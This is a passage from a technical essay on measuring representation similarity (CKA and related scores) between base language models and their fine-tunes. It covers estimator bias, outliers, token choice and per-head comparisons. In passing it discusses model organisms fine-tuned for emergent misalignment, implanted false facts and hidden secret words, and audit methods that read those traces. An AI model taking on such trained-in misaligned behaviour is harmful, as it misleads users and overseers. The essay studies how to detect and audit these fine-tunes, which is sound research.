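The effective dimension never exceeds $d$, so the table shows the worst case, and the real baseline can be far lower. Suppose one direction of the 2,048-dimensional layer carries half the variance and the others share the rest equally. The effective dimension is then about 4, and unrelated activations score about 0.03 on 150 prompts. Baselines can also differ between heads of the same width. For a head with 128 dimensions, the baseline is 0.40 if the effective dimension is 100 and 0.03 if it is 5.

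Estimating $\gamma$ from few inputs is unreliable because $n$ centred activations span at most $n-1$ directions. For the isotropic layer, 150 prompts give an apparent effective dimension of about 140 instead of 2,048. Putting 140 into the formula gives a baseline of 0.48 instead of the true 0.93. A researcher can avoid estimating $\gamma$ by shuffling one model's rows and recomputing the score, because shuffling doesn't change the eigenvalues.

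### The bias in a base and its fine-tune

A fine-tuned model and its base are not unrelated, but the bias affects them too. Let $\rho$ be the score they would get with unlimited inputs. If the data is normal and both models have effective dimension $\gamma$, the standard score is about

$$\rho + (1-\rho)\,\frac{\gamma}{\gamma+n+1}$$

The bias moves the score from its true value toward 1, covering a fraction of that distance equal to the baseline for noise. Suppose a head and a layer both have a true score of 0.80. On 150 prompts, under the isotropic assumption, the head scores 0.89 and the layer 0.99. Fine-tuning changed both equally by this measure, but a researcher who saw these scores might conclude that it changed the head and barely changed the layer. On 10,000 independent inputs, the head scores 0.80 and the layer 0.83.

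Raw scores therefore cannot be compared between heads and layers, or between models of different width, unless the inputs far outnumber the effective dimensions. This problem affected a prominent claim, reported in several studies, that neural networks represent the world more similarly as they grow. Gröger and colleagues found that for global measures such as CKA, most of this trend disappeared once they corrected for width and for the practice of reporting the best match among many pairs of layers.

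Mutual nearest neighbours is much less prone to scoring unrelated activations highly. With $k$ neighbours and $n$ prompts, the expected overlap between unrelated activations is $k/(n-1)$ at any width, or about 0.07 for ten neighbours among 150 prompts. The baseline for Procrustes distance depends on width, as it does for CKA.

### Random, shuffled and real recordings

Murphy and colleagues began by demonstrating the bias on random matrices. They compared a matrix of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with others that had 1,024 rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns. Standard CKA rose with the number of columns, from roughly 0.07 to 0.71 according to the formula for unequal widths. The score approaches 1 only if both matrices become very wide. Two corrected scores, debiased CKA and the modified RV coefficient, stayed near zero.

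They then compared two image-recognition networks, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, with brain recordings of people looking at the same pictures. One dataset used functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in small volumes of the brain called voxels, and covered 720 pictures. The other used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures magnetic fields with sensors around the head, and covered 1,854 pictures. Each dataset had three participants. In the fMRI data, the primary visual cortex (V1) had between 839 and 1,104 voxels per person, so it had more features (voxels) than inputs (pictures).

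Each comparison used the recordings in the correct order, the same recordings with their rows shuffled, and a random matrix of the same shape. Standard CKA was high even for the random matrix. It was slightly higher for correctly ordered fMRI data than for shuffled fMRI data, and equal for ordered and shuffled MEG data. Someone who saw only the standard scores for the real recordings would conclude that both networks resembled the brain in both kinds of data. Debiased CKA was zero for random and shuffled data, slightly positive for correctly ordered fMRI data from V1, and showed no alignment for MEG. It also recovered the known pattern, hidden by standard CKA, that early visual regions resemble early network layers and later regions resemble later layers.

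Random numbers with the same mean and standard deviation as each voxel still scored like plain noise, not like the shuffled recordings. Murphy and colleagues suggest that standard CKA is partly sensitive to a general structure that all fMRI data shares. A simpler explanation is that the random numbers and the shuffled recordings differ in effective dimension. Shuffling the rows preserves the correlations between voxels, which keep the effective dimension low. Independent random numbers have no such correlations, so their effective dimension is high even when every voxel's mean and spread match. If so, random numbers are a poor baseline for real activations.

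### Removing self-comparisons

In the noise calculation, the expected numerator comes entirely from the diagonals of the two Gram matrices. The $n$ products of diagonal entries average about $d^2$ each, while the off-diagonal products average zero. The simplest correction is to set both diagonals to zero, which gives the modified RV coefficient.

This removes most, but not all, of the bias. Centring subtracts an average that includes the input itself, which makes the off-diagonal entries slightly negative in both models. For 150 prompts and 2,048 isotropic dimensions, the same kind of calculation gives an expected score of about 0.08.

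Song and colleagues (2012) derived an estimator of HSIC that has no bias at all. Once the centring is written out, HSIC consists of averages over two, three or four different inputs. The standard estimator also includes terms in which one input fills two of these places, and Song's estimator leaves all of them out. With $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ for the uncentred Gram matrices with zeros on the diagonal, it is

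$$\mathrm{HSIC}_u = \frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L) + \frac{(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde L\mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\tilde L\,\mathbf 1\right]$$

Debiased CKA uses this estimator for all three HSIC values in the ratio. The score can be as low as −1. A small negative score is noise around zero and doesn't mean the two models arrange the inputs in opposite ways. With 150 unrelated inputs, most scores fall within about 0.02 of zero.

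The debiased estimator needs at least four inputs, and with exactly four it is nearly useless. In the earlier example with the doubled coordinate, standard CKA was 0.86, but debiased CKA is exactly 1 because its version of centring leaves so few independent entries in each four-by-four table that the two tables become proportional.

### A ratio with no unbiased estimator

CKA is biased even when its three HSIC values are unbiased, because it divides them and takes a square root. For example, an estimate that is equally often 1 and 3 averages 2, but its reciprocal averages 2/3, not 1/2. Song's estimator removes the bias from the HSIC values, but Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that the ratio keeps a bias of order $1/n$, though this bias was small in their tests. Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations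 are not Enough I*, is therefore not quite right to credit the estimator with removing linear CKA's upward bias of that order. When there are several independent batches of inputs, averaging the HSIC values across batches before computing CKA reduces this bias, while averaging the CKA scores of the batches leaves it as large as in a single batch.

Xiong and colleagues prove that no estimator computed from a fixed number of units can remove this bias in every case. In their construction, every unit of one network responds in the same way, while a unit of the other responds that way with probability $p$ and in an unrelated way otherwise. The true CKA is then $p/\sqrt{p^2+(1-p)^2}$. The average of any such estimator is a polynomial in $p$, but the true CKA is not, so the average can't equal the true CKA throughout a range of values of $p$. The construction samples units, but similar reasoning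 applies when the units are fixed and $p$ is the share of one kind of input.

Their alternative is the centred kernel distance (CKD), which uses the same three quantities without dividing:

$$\mathrm{CKD}^2 = \mathrm{HSIC}(K,K) + \mathrm{HSIC}(L,L) - 2\,\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)$$

A sum of unbiased estimates is unbiased, so the squared distance has an unbiased estimator. They also bound its variance. With $n$ inputs and with $N_X$ and $N_Y$ sampled features,

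$$\mathrm{Var} < C\left[\mathrm{CKD}^2\,\varepsilon + \varepsilon^2\right], \qquad \varepsilon = \frac1n + \frac1{N_X} + \frac1{N_Y}$$

The constant $C$ depends on how extreme the activations get. The rate does not depend on the dimension of the input space, so complex inputs don't by themselves require many more samples. The bound tightens as the two models become more alike, which helps when comparing a base with a lightly trained fine-tune. However, it is too loose to provide error bars, because the proof's constant includes an unoptimised factor of 65,536. The paper recommends bootstrapping for error bars, which means recomputing the distance on resampled inputs and features. But according to the paper, the bootstrap is unreliable when the distance is close to zero, as it may well be for a lightly trained fine-tune.

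Unlike CKA, this distance depends on the scale of the activations. In the doubling example, the sums of squares for the two tables are 8 and 68 and the cross term is 20, so the squared distance before averaging is $8 + 68 - 40 = 36$. If fine-tuning had doubled both coordinates, CKA would be 1 but the squared distance would be 72. A change of scale may be worth detecting when we compare a base model with its fine-tune at one site. However, raw distances are no more comparable than raw CKA scores across layers whose activations differ in size.

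### When features are a sample

Debiased CKA allows for having only some of the possible inputs. Neuroscientists also have only some of the features, because electrodes pick up a small fraction of the neurons in a brain region. Chun and colleagues show that this pulls the debiased score down. The denominator compares each population with itself and so multiplies each recorded neuron by itself, which inflates the result. The numerator compares two separate sets of neurons and contains no such products. If all neurons have equal variance, both populations have effective dimension $\gamma$ and the researcher records $Q$ neurons from each, then

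$$\mathbb{E}[\text{debiased CKA}] \approx \frac{\mathrm{CKA}}{1 + (\gamma-1)/Q}$$

In one of their synthetic tests, the two populations matched perfectly and had an effective dimension of 300. With 200 neurons from each, the formula gives 0.40, although the true score is 1. Their correction leaves out the product of a neuron with itself, much as Song's estimator leaves out the product of an input with itself. They also tested the correction on recordings from the visual cortex of two monkeys, where two separate groups of electrodes in the same region should score 1 on average. The corrected score was close to 1 even with few electrodes, while standard and debiased CKA were both far too low.

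They therefore dispute Murphy and colleagues' view that debiasing makes CKA insensitive to the number of features. Debiased CKA is zero for random matrices because it corrects for the limited number of inputs, and even standard CKA would be zero for these matrices if the number of inputs were unlimited. Their objection is sound for brain recordings, because the debiased score still depends on how many neurons the researcher recorded when the true similarity is above zero.

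A researcher can read every dimension of a language model's layer or head, so there is usually no sampling of features to correct for. Chun and colleagues mention a network layer as a case where all the features can be observed. Their correction removes the product of each dimension with itself, but these products belong in the score when the question is about these particular 2,048 dimensions. If the dimensions are nearly uncorrelated, removing these products leaves a denominator close to zero, and two identical layers can score far above 1. Rotating the activations also changes which products count as self-products, so the corrected score depends on the choice of axes, which is arbitrary in the residual stream.

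Treating features as a sample makes sense in a few situations:

- A researcher saves memory by storing a random 200 of the 2,048 dimensions. If they keep the same 200 columns from the base and the fine-tune, the numerator contains self-products too. This matches Chun and colleagues' comparison of repeated trials on the same neurons, so the correction has to cover the numerator as well.
- The claim is about a larger population of units, for example what a wider network trained in the same way would represent.
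- One side of the comparison is a brain.

### Tokens from one document

These formulas all assume that the $n$ inputs are independent. Separately written prompts are nearly independent, but tokens from one document are not, because they share a topic, a style and much of their context.

As an extreme case, suppose a researcher collects 100 tokens from each of 100 documents, and all the tokens in a document have the same activation. The matrix has 10,000 rows, but only 100 of them are distinct. Repeating every row equally often doesn't change standard CKA, so isotropic noise in 2,048 dimensions scores 0.95, the same as it would for 100 inputs. The formula with $n = 10{,}000$ gives 0.17.

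Debiasing barely lowers the score, because it removes each token's product with itself but keeps its products with the 99 other tokens in the same document. Those products are just as large in this example, so the debiased score is also about 0.95.

Real tokens are less alike than that. In a milder model, a share $s$ of the variance is common to all tokens in a document, and the rest is independent from token to token. For unrelated isotropic activations and $G$ long documents, the debiased score then averages about

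$$\frac{s^2 d}{s^2 d + G}$$

With 2,048 dimensions and 100 documents, the formula gives a score of 0.17 if the documents account for a tenth of the variance and 0.65 if they account for three tenths. Taking more tokens from each document doesn't lower these scores, because the formula depends on the number of documents. A lower effective dimension would lower the scores, as it does for standard CKA.

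Xiong and colleagues describe a related problem in brain recordings, where noise can affect many neurons at once during a trial. The resulting bias doesn't shrink with more stimuli or more neurons. To avoid it, they show each stimulus twice and never multiply responses from two neurons on the same trial. By the same logic, a language model comparison could leave out every product between tokens of the same document, including in the centring terms. Using one row per document is simpler. The bootstrap for error bars should then resample whole documents rather than individual tokens.

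Prompts built from one template, paraphrases of one question and repeated answers to one prompt are also not fully independent inputs. Haseeb and Tahir have 1,344 texts, eight answers to each of 168 prompts, but the number of independent inputs for a similarity score would be closer to 168.

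## What does a high or low score between a base and its fine-tune mean?

Using enough independent inputs removes the bias, but even then a score close to 1 can go with a large change in the model. Take four inputs and two dimensions again. This time the base has a large first coordinate and a small second one, and fine-tuning deletes the second:

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ -10 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \ (\text{base}), \qquad Y = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ -10 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \ (\text{fine-tune})$$

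In the fine-tuned model, inputs 3 and 4 have the same activation, so nothing computed from this site alone can distinguish them. $X^\top X$ has 200 and 2 on its diagonal, while $Y^\top Y$ and $X^\top Y$ both have 200 and 0. The score is

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{200^2}{\sqrt{200^2 + 2^2}\,\sqrt{200^2}} \approx 0.99995$$

Rounded to two decimals, this is 1.00.

### How a direction can vanish from the score

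The deleted column carried about 1% of the base's variance. CKA squares the variances before adding them up, so the two columns count in the ratio 40,000 to 4, and the deleted one has only 0.01% of the weight. More generally, if fine-tuning deletes some principal components and leaves the others alone,

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{\text{kept}} \lambda_i^2}{\sum_{\text{all}} \lambda_i^2}}$$

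This weighting suits comparisons of separately trained networks, which Kornblith and colleagues had in mind, because such networks agree mostly in their largest components. It suits model diffing less well. If later layers use the second coordinate to determine whether the model refuses a request, deleting that coordinate could greatly change the model's behaviour.

Fine-tuning barely changes CKA when it erases a small direction, but lowers CKA a lot when it enlarges one until its variance is close to that of the largest directions. If fine-tuning multiplies the second column by ten instead of deleting it, CKA falls to 0.71, because the column now has as much variance as the first.

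Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested for this weakness using BERT, an early transformer language model. They wanted a measure to be sensitive to changes that affect what a network can do, and specific enough to respond little to changes that don't. To test sensitivity, they deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, smallest first, and trained a linear classifier to recognise a sentence's sentiment from what remained. They called a deletion detectable once it produced a larger distance than that between two BERTs trained from different random seeds.

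| Measure | Share of components deleted before detection | Classifier accuracy by then (80% at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |

Guessing would give 50%. CKA detected the damage to BERT's last layer, which has 768 dimensions, only when about 23 components were left. Projection-weighted CCA, a version of CCA that gives more weight to the directions that matter most in the layer, has the best results in the table, but it failed the specificity test because it placed layer 7 of one BERT further from layer 7 of another than from any other layer in its own network. CKA did much better on that test.

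The detection threshold in this test is the distance between two BERTs trained from different seeds, which is too high for a fine-tune because a base and a lightly trained copy differ far less. A researcher could instead use the distance between two runs of the same fine-tuning recipe. CKA might then detect a deletion earlier, though it would still give small components very little weight.

Ding and colleagues then built benchmarks with 30,480 examples in total. On each benchmark, they correlated a measure's distances with differences in function, such as a classifier's accuracy or the model's accuracy on unfamiliar data. CKA and CCA fell short on the tests that varied layer depth and deleted components, while the Procrustes distance did consistently well. On one set of models, no measure did better than chance. *ReSi* (2024) is a later benchmark for similarity measures, with public code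 and models.

High scores are common for real fine-tunes. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) compared Gemma 3 1B, a small instruction-tuned model from Google, with four fine-tuned versions of it. Three were trained on 2,000 examples each, the first to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the second to do school mathematics and the third to refuse harmful requests. The fourth was trained to call software tools on only 50 examples. Training could change all the weights. Chopra compared each version's activations with the original model's, token by token, using plain cosine similarity at layers 7, 13 and 22 of 26 on 100 held-out texts per task (13 for tool calling). The similarity never fell below 0.960.

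A cosine of 0.96 between a base model's activation and its fine-tune's still allows a sizable difference. The angle between them is 16 degrees, and if they are equally long, the displacement between them is 28% of that length. Plain cosine also doesn't subtract the mean, which can raise the score. Suppose a vector common to all tokens, and the same in both models, makes up 90% of each activation's squared length. An overall cosine of 0.96 then means a cosine of only 0.6 for the part that varies from token to token.

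Chopra also passed both sets of activations through a sparse autoencoder, a learned dictionary that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features. Here the similarity was much lower, especially in the late layer:

| Fine-tune, end of training | Activations, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Features, layer 7 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence inference | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
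| Mathematics | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Refusal | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

Chopra takes the gap as evidence that fine-tuning rewrites narrow parts of the representation. Some of the gap may come from the dictionary. A feature is off until its input passes a threshold, so a modest displacement can switch features on and off. The dictionary was also trained on the base's activations, so it may describe the shifted activations badly. Adding random displacements to the base's activations, of the same length as those from fine-tuning, would show how far feature similarity falls because of the size of the change alone.

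### How one input can sink the score

The opposite error is also possible. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out what happens when two sets of activations are identical except that some rows of one have moved. Suppose a share $\rho$ of the rows stays in place and the rest move a distance $c$ in one direction. As $c$ grows, linear CKA approaches

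$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|\mu_S\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x\|^2}\,\sqrt{\gamma}$$

Here $\mu_S$ is the mean of the rows that did not move, $\mathbb{E}\,\|x\|^2$ is the average squared length of all the original rows after centring, and $\gamma$ is the effective dimension. For a single moved row of typical length, the limit simplifies to $\sqrt{\gamma}/(n-1)$. With 150 prompts and an effective dimension of 25, the limit is 0.03, although 149 of the 150 activations are the same in both models.

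Such a move need not affect behaviour. If the next layer's weights are orthogonal to the direction of the move, its computation doesn't change. Davari and colleagues also show that moving the representations of two groups of inputs apart can lower CKA even though the same linear classifier still separates them with the same margin. In another experiment, they optimised a network's activations to raise or lower CKA with little effect on its outputs.

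Real shifts are finite, so it helps to see how quickly the score falls. Suppose the base's activations on 150 prompts vary equally in 25 directions and have a typical length of 1. Fine-tuning adds the same vector to the activations of some of the prompts:

| Prompts shifted | Length of the shift | Standard CKA |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 0.99 |
| One | 10 | 0.30 |
| Half | 1 | 0.57 |
| All | Any | 1 |

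(For a single prompt, the vector is at right angles to that prompt's own activation. For half the prompts, the two halves start with the same mean.)

A shift ten times as long as a typical activation is plausible when every token has its own row, because in many transformers the activation at the very first token is far larger than at any other. A change there can dominate the comparison. If both models share the outlier, the score is too high instead. Two models that agree only on one activation of length 10 would score about 0.84 in the same setting.

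Debiasing helps with a single outlier because it removes the product of each input with itself. An outlier shared by the unrelated models then contributes almost nothing, and their score drops to about zero. When only one model has the outlier, debiasing raises the score from 0.30 to about 0.62, which is better but still misleading. Debiasing doesn't help when many rows are large in the same way, as the first tokens of a hundred texts would be, because their products with one another remain. Leaving out the first token of every text is simpler.

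Shared outliers have misled researchers before. Several studies found that in very wide or deep networks, many consecutive late layers have high CKA with one another. Nguyen and colleagues later traced this pattern to a few dominant inputs, as Davari and colleagues recount.

### The text and the coordinates behind a low score

Even without outliers, the score depends on which tokens supply the rows. Gain, Singh and Ekbal (2026), in *One Model to Translate Them All?*, fully fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, the same base that Haseeb and Tahir used, on translation between English and four Indian languages. They trained a separate model for each direction, on between 5 and 10 million sentence pairs. Then they ran the base and each fine-tuned model on the same translation examples, averaged the activations over either the source sentence or its translation, and computed linear CKA. These are some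 of the scores for the last three of the 36 layers:

| Fine-tune | Text averaged over | Layer 34 | Layer 35 | Layer 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Hindi | English source | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| English to Hindi | Hindi translation | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| English to Tamil | English source | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| English to Tamil | Tamil translation | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Hindi to English | Hindi source | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
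| Hindi to English | English translation | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.79 |

At layer 34, the English-to-Hindi model seems to have changed most in how it processes English, and at layer 36, in how it produces Hindi. Both similarity scores are for the same fine-tune, which raised translation quality from 5.9 to 29.2 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with a reference translation. The model therefore had a similarity score of 0.94 even though its behaviour had changed a great deal.

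Gain and colleagues conclude that the final layer reorganises around the target language. They use the standard formula, which is biased upward, so the bias can't explain a score as low as 0.15. A few very large coordinates might explain it. In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026), Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on bad medical advice. They found that CKA with the base was also lowest at the last layer in all three models, and that a few hidden dimensions with very large values dominated this difference.

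Rescaling every dimension to the same variance before computing CKA moved the lowest score from the last layer to layer 13 of 32 in the Llama model and layer 15 of 36 in Qwen3-4B, but left it at the last layer in Qwen2.5-14B. This rescaling depends on the choice of axes, which would be a problem for two separately trained networks but is acceptable for a fine-tune that shares its base's coordinates. The same check on the translation models would show whether the drop at layer 36 involves the whole representation or only a few coordinates.

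The translation models also show that fine-tunes can be much closer to one another than to their base. On the English source text at layer 36, each of the four models translating from English scored about 0.6 with the base but averaged 0.95 to 0.97 with the other three.

### A displacement that every input shares

In the table of shifted prompts, adding a vector to half of the prompts lowered CKA to 0.57, while adding it to all of them left CKA at 1. CKA therefore misses a shift shared by all prompts, which matters for model organisms because that shift can carry information about the fine-tuning. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that the average displacement between base and fine-tuned activations often reveals what a model was trained on, even when measured on unrelated text.

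They took 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and ran each through the base and the fine-tuned model. At the middle layer, they computed the displacement at each of the first five tokens and averaged it over all the samples, which gave one vector per position. They call the method the Activation Difference Lens, and it interprets these vectors in two main ways:

- Patchscope inserts the vector, suitably scaled, into a prompt where the model's task is to repeat a token, and records which tokens the model then predicts.
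- Steering adds the vector to the fine-tuned model's activations at every token while it answers ordinary questions.

For a model trained on risky financial advice, Patchscope returned tokens such as "stocks", "options" and "investments". When steered and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about tripling risk and high-growth stocks. The web text had no particular connection to finance.

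The study covered 33 organisms made from seven models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had emergent misalignment, six had learned a game of guessing a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens at the best position were relevant to the training topic, averaged over the organisms of each type and model.

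Minder and colleagues wanted to check that they weren't reading their own meaning into the vectors, so they gave the results to an agent built on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each organism had been trained on. Another model graded the agent's answers from 1 to 5, where 2 meant roughly that the agent had found the general topic.

| What the agent had | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
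|---|---|---|
| Activation results only | 82% | 24% |
| Activation results and 5 prompts to both models | 91% | 30% |
| 50 prompts to both models, no activation results | 39% | 1% |

The traces were weaker at later positions but still present. They also remained when the researchers subtracted the activations of the raw pretrained model instead of those of the chat model that the fine-tuned model came from. This comparison was harder because the difference then included all the changes from chat training, but the agent did about as well.

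A readable vector might still have no role in what the model does. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned activation that lies along the average displacement $\bar\delta$ with the base's value and kept the rest:

$$\tilde h = P\,h_{\text{base}} + (I - P)\,h_{\text{ft}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^\top}{\|\bar\delta\|^2}$$

In three small models that had learned false facts, this made the model worse at predicting its own training documents. It also made two of them better at predicting ordinary text. Replacing the activation along the difference between two random tokens' activations had almost no effect in most cases. In the third model, a Gemma, the effect on ordinary text was no larger than the effect of these random replacements.

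Minder and colleagues suspect that overfitting causes these traces. Every training document concerns the same subject, so the model can lower its loss by representing that subject all the time. Mixing one part ordinary text with ten parts training data weakened the traces considerably, and with equal parts the agent's average score was no longer above 2. But the mixing sometimes also made models learn the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B. Ordinary chat training left almost no such traces, so model organisms are unusual in having them.

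CKA at the same site doesn't respond to this displacement, because centring removes any vector $v$ that fine-tuning adds to every row. Since $H\mathbf{1} = 0$, we have $H(X + \mathbf{1}v^\top) = HX$. Steering makes this kind of change. If a researcher adds a vector at layer 12 that turns every answer into investment advice, the CKA between the steered and unsteered activations at that layer, on the same text, will still be 1.

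In a real organism the displacement also varies between inputs, and that part can lower CKA. The total splits cleanly into the two:

$$\sum_i \|\delta_i\|^2 = n\,\|\bar\delta\|^2 + \sum_i \|\delta_i - \bar\delta\|^2$$

For the three prompts in the first table, about a burn, savings and a river, the total change is 1.10. The mean accounts for 0.57 of it, so centring discards about half of the change. Minder and colleagues show that the mean is informative, but we can't infer from this how much of the change it accounts for in their model organisms.

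A mean shift can still lower CKA in two cases. If the rows come from different token positions and the mean displacement differs between positions, centring removes only the overall mean, and the remaining differences can lower the score. A constant shift can also affect later layers differently on different inputs, so a shift that leaves CKA at 1 in layer 12 can lower it in layer 20. Reporting $\|\bar\delta\|$ next to the CKA score is an easy way to show the shift that centring removes. Leaving out the centring would not work, because the base's own large mean would push every score towards 1.

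### A dip at one layer

Researchers often plot CKA for every layer and look for the lowest point. Ciaperoni and colleagues did this in their main experiment, after using LoRA to fine-tune Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on bad medical advice. On 150 medical prompts, the early layers of the base and fine-tuned models were nearly alike, but CKA fell in the last three of 24 layers and was lowest at layer 22. The profile was almost the same for paraphrased prompts and across three fine-tuning runs with different seeds (correlations of 0.99).

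The paper describes no debiasing, and 150 prompts are few for a layer of this model, which has 896 dimensions. Because the bias is smaller in layers with a lower effective dimension, such a layer can look like a dip even if fine-tuning changed it no more than its neighbours. Repeating the measurement with new seeds or paraphrases wouldn't expose this, because the bias would be the same each time. (The scores are also described as averages over prompts. If that means a separate CKA over the tokens of each prompt, every score rests on a single short text.)

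To test whether layer 22 mattered, they copied the base's activations at that layer into the fine-tuned model as it wrote its answers. On 93 prompts describing urgent symptoms, the base recommended urgent care 29.0% of the time and the fine-tuned model 10.8%. With the copied activations, the fine-tuned model's rate rose to 22.6%. Copying activations at layer 3 instead did not raise the rate significantly.

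This is good evidence that the activations at layer 22 carry much of the behavioural change, but weaker evidence that the dip in CKA marks the right layer. Copying at layer 22 overwrites the output of nearly all the fine-tuned layers and leaves only two to act afterwards, while copying at layer 3 leaves 21. Recovery should therefore be greater at layer 22 regardless of which layer has the lowest CKA, so layers 20 and 21 would have been more informative controls.

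The same doubt applies to their larger models. In Qwen3-4B, the rescaled score was lowest at layer 15, but copying there produced several garbled answers, so they used layer 13. In Qwen2.5-14B, the score was lowest at the last layer, where copying trivially reproduces the base's output, so they used the third-to-last layer. Copying moved the answers towards the base's in all three models, including the one where they hadn't chosen the layer by its score.

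### What a reader may infer

A high bias-corrected score means that the highest-variance directions still arrange the inputs in much the same way. This rules out some changes, such as a new direction that varies between inputs and has grown as large as the largest old ones. But in a layer with 25 equally strong directions, deleting one still leaves a CKA of 0.98. Showing that fine-tuning changed little also requires measuring the size of the displacement, split into its mean and the rest, and testing the model's behaviour.

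A low score means that the dominant arrangement differs for at least some of the inputs. A researcher can find out how many by recomputing the score with each input left out in turn. In the single shifted prompt example, leaving out that prompt would raise CKA from 0.30 to 1. If the score stays low whichever input is left out, and also after removing first tokens and rescaling dimensions, the change is probably widespread on that kind of text. Harmless fine-tuning might cause the same change.

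A dip in CKA at one layer shows where the running total in the residual stream differs most in relative terms, which may not be where training changed the weights. Suppose that at layer 22 the base's two columns are (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1), and the fine-tuned model has lost the second. CKA is 0.71. Layer 23 then adds nine times the first column to that column in both models, making it (10, −10, 0, 0). This gives the activations in the example at the start of this section, and CKA rises to 0.99995. The fine-tuned model still lacks the second column, but the difference is now small relative to what the models share. The loss may have begun well before layer 22. A researcher can get closer to its origin by comparing what each layer, or each part of a layer, adds to the stream, although those contributions also change when their inputs do.

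## How is the comparison made for single attention heads?

Attention's contribution to the residual stream is the sum of its heads' projected outputs, so a researcher can score each head separately instead of the whole layer. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the base of Haseeb and Tahir's organisms, has 36 layers of 16 heads, which gives 576 scores. The procedure is short:

1. Choose $n$ separately written texts, and decide which token or tokens of each text will supply rows. Both models get exactly the same tokens.
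2. Run the base on every text. At each layer, record the vector that enters the output projection. It holds all the heads' raw outputs side by side, so cut it into pieces of $d_{\text{head}}$ numbers, one per head.
3. Do the same with the fine-tuned model, with its LoRA update switched on.
4. Multiply each raw output by the block of $W_O$ that belongs to that head in the same model. In the fine-tuned model, this block includes the update.
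5. For each head, stack the results into $X$ for the base and $Y$ for the fine-tune, subtract the column means and compute debiased CKA.
6. Arrange the scores in a grid with one row per layer and one column per head.
7. Fill a second grid with the size of each head's displacement, split into its mean and the rest.

The second grid is needed because CKA does not measure how much a head adds to the residual stream. A head that adds almost nothing can have a very low score and hardly matter. The debiased estimator does its own centring, so the subtraction in step 5 is mathematically redundant, but it avoids rounding errors when the mean is much larger than the variation around it.

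Storing the projected outputs takes a lot of memory. For 168 prompts with one row each, the 576 heads produce about 200 million numbers per model. CKA needs only the dot products between rows, though, and a researcher can get these from shorter vectors. If one head's block of $W_O$ factors into a matrix $Q$ with orthonormal columns and a small square matrix $R$, then

$$W_O = QR \quad\Rightarrow\quad (W_O z_i)^\top (W_O z_j) = (R z_i)^\top (R z_j)$$

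Each $Rz$ has only 128 entries instead of 2,048, which reduces the total to about 12 million.

### Which tokens supply the rows?

Using only the last token of each prompt gives one row per text, so the rows are nearly independent. In a chat model, this token usually belongs to the template around every prompt, so the rows all come from the same token and differ only through the context before it. However, a head that responds to the word "dose" in the middle of a question may do nothing at the last token, and the score would then miss a change in that response.

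Averaging over all the tokens also gives one row per text, but it dilutes local changes. If fine-tuning alters a head's output at one token in 50, the average moves by a fiftieth of that change. Giving every token its own row keeps the change visible, but the rows are then far from independent, and much of the variance between them may only reflect which word appears at which position.

Choosing which token to compare is easier for classifiers. *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers* (2021) compared models such as ALBERT with their pretrained versions at a single token, the one whose final activation feeds the classifier. Everything the classifier uses has to pass through that token. In a model that writes text, the last prompt token plays this role only for the first word of the answer.

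Comparing the models on prompt tokens shows how they differ before either has generated anything. On answer tokens, the comparison shows how they process a fixed text that at least one of them might never have generated, such as a harmful answer that would have been unlikely from the base. The two comparisons can give very different results, as they did for Gain and colleagues' translation models, so a study should report them separately.

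It is best to leave out the rows for any opening that all the texts share. In a left-to-right model, the activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so if every prompt opens with the same 20 tokens of template and system message, those 20 rows are identical in every text. They add no information, and the first is often an outlier.

Later tokens should still be allowed to attend to the first token, because removing that attention and rescaling the rest would change what the head computes. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) found that on ordinary web text, the first position receives 40% of attention in GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B, 49% in Qwen-3-14B and 65% in two Llama models. If fine-tuning moves a head's attention from the first token to the words of the question,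 the comparison should count that as a real change.

### Coordinates inside a head

Steps 4 and 5 use the projected output because a head's raw output depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. A value matrix $W_V$ turns the stream vector $x_i$ at each token (after some rescaling) into the short vector that the head averages. With $p_{ti}$ for the attention that token $t$ gives to token $i$,

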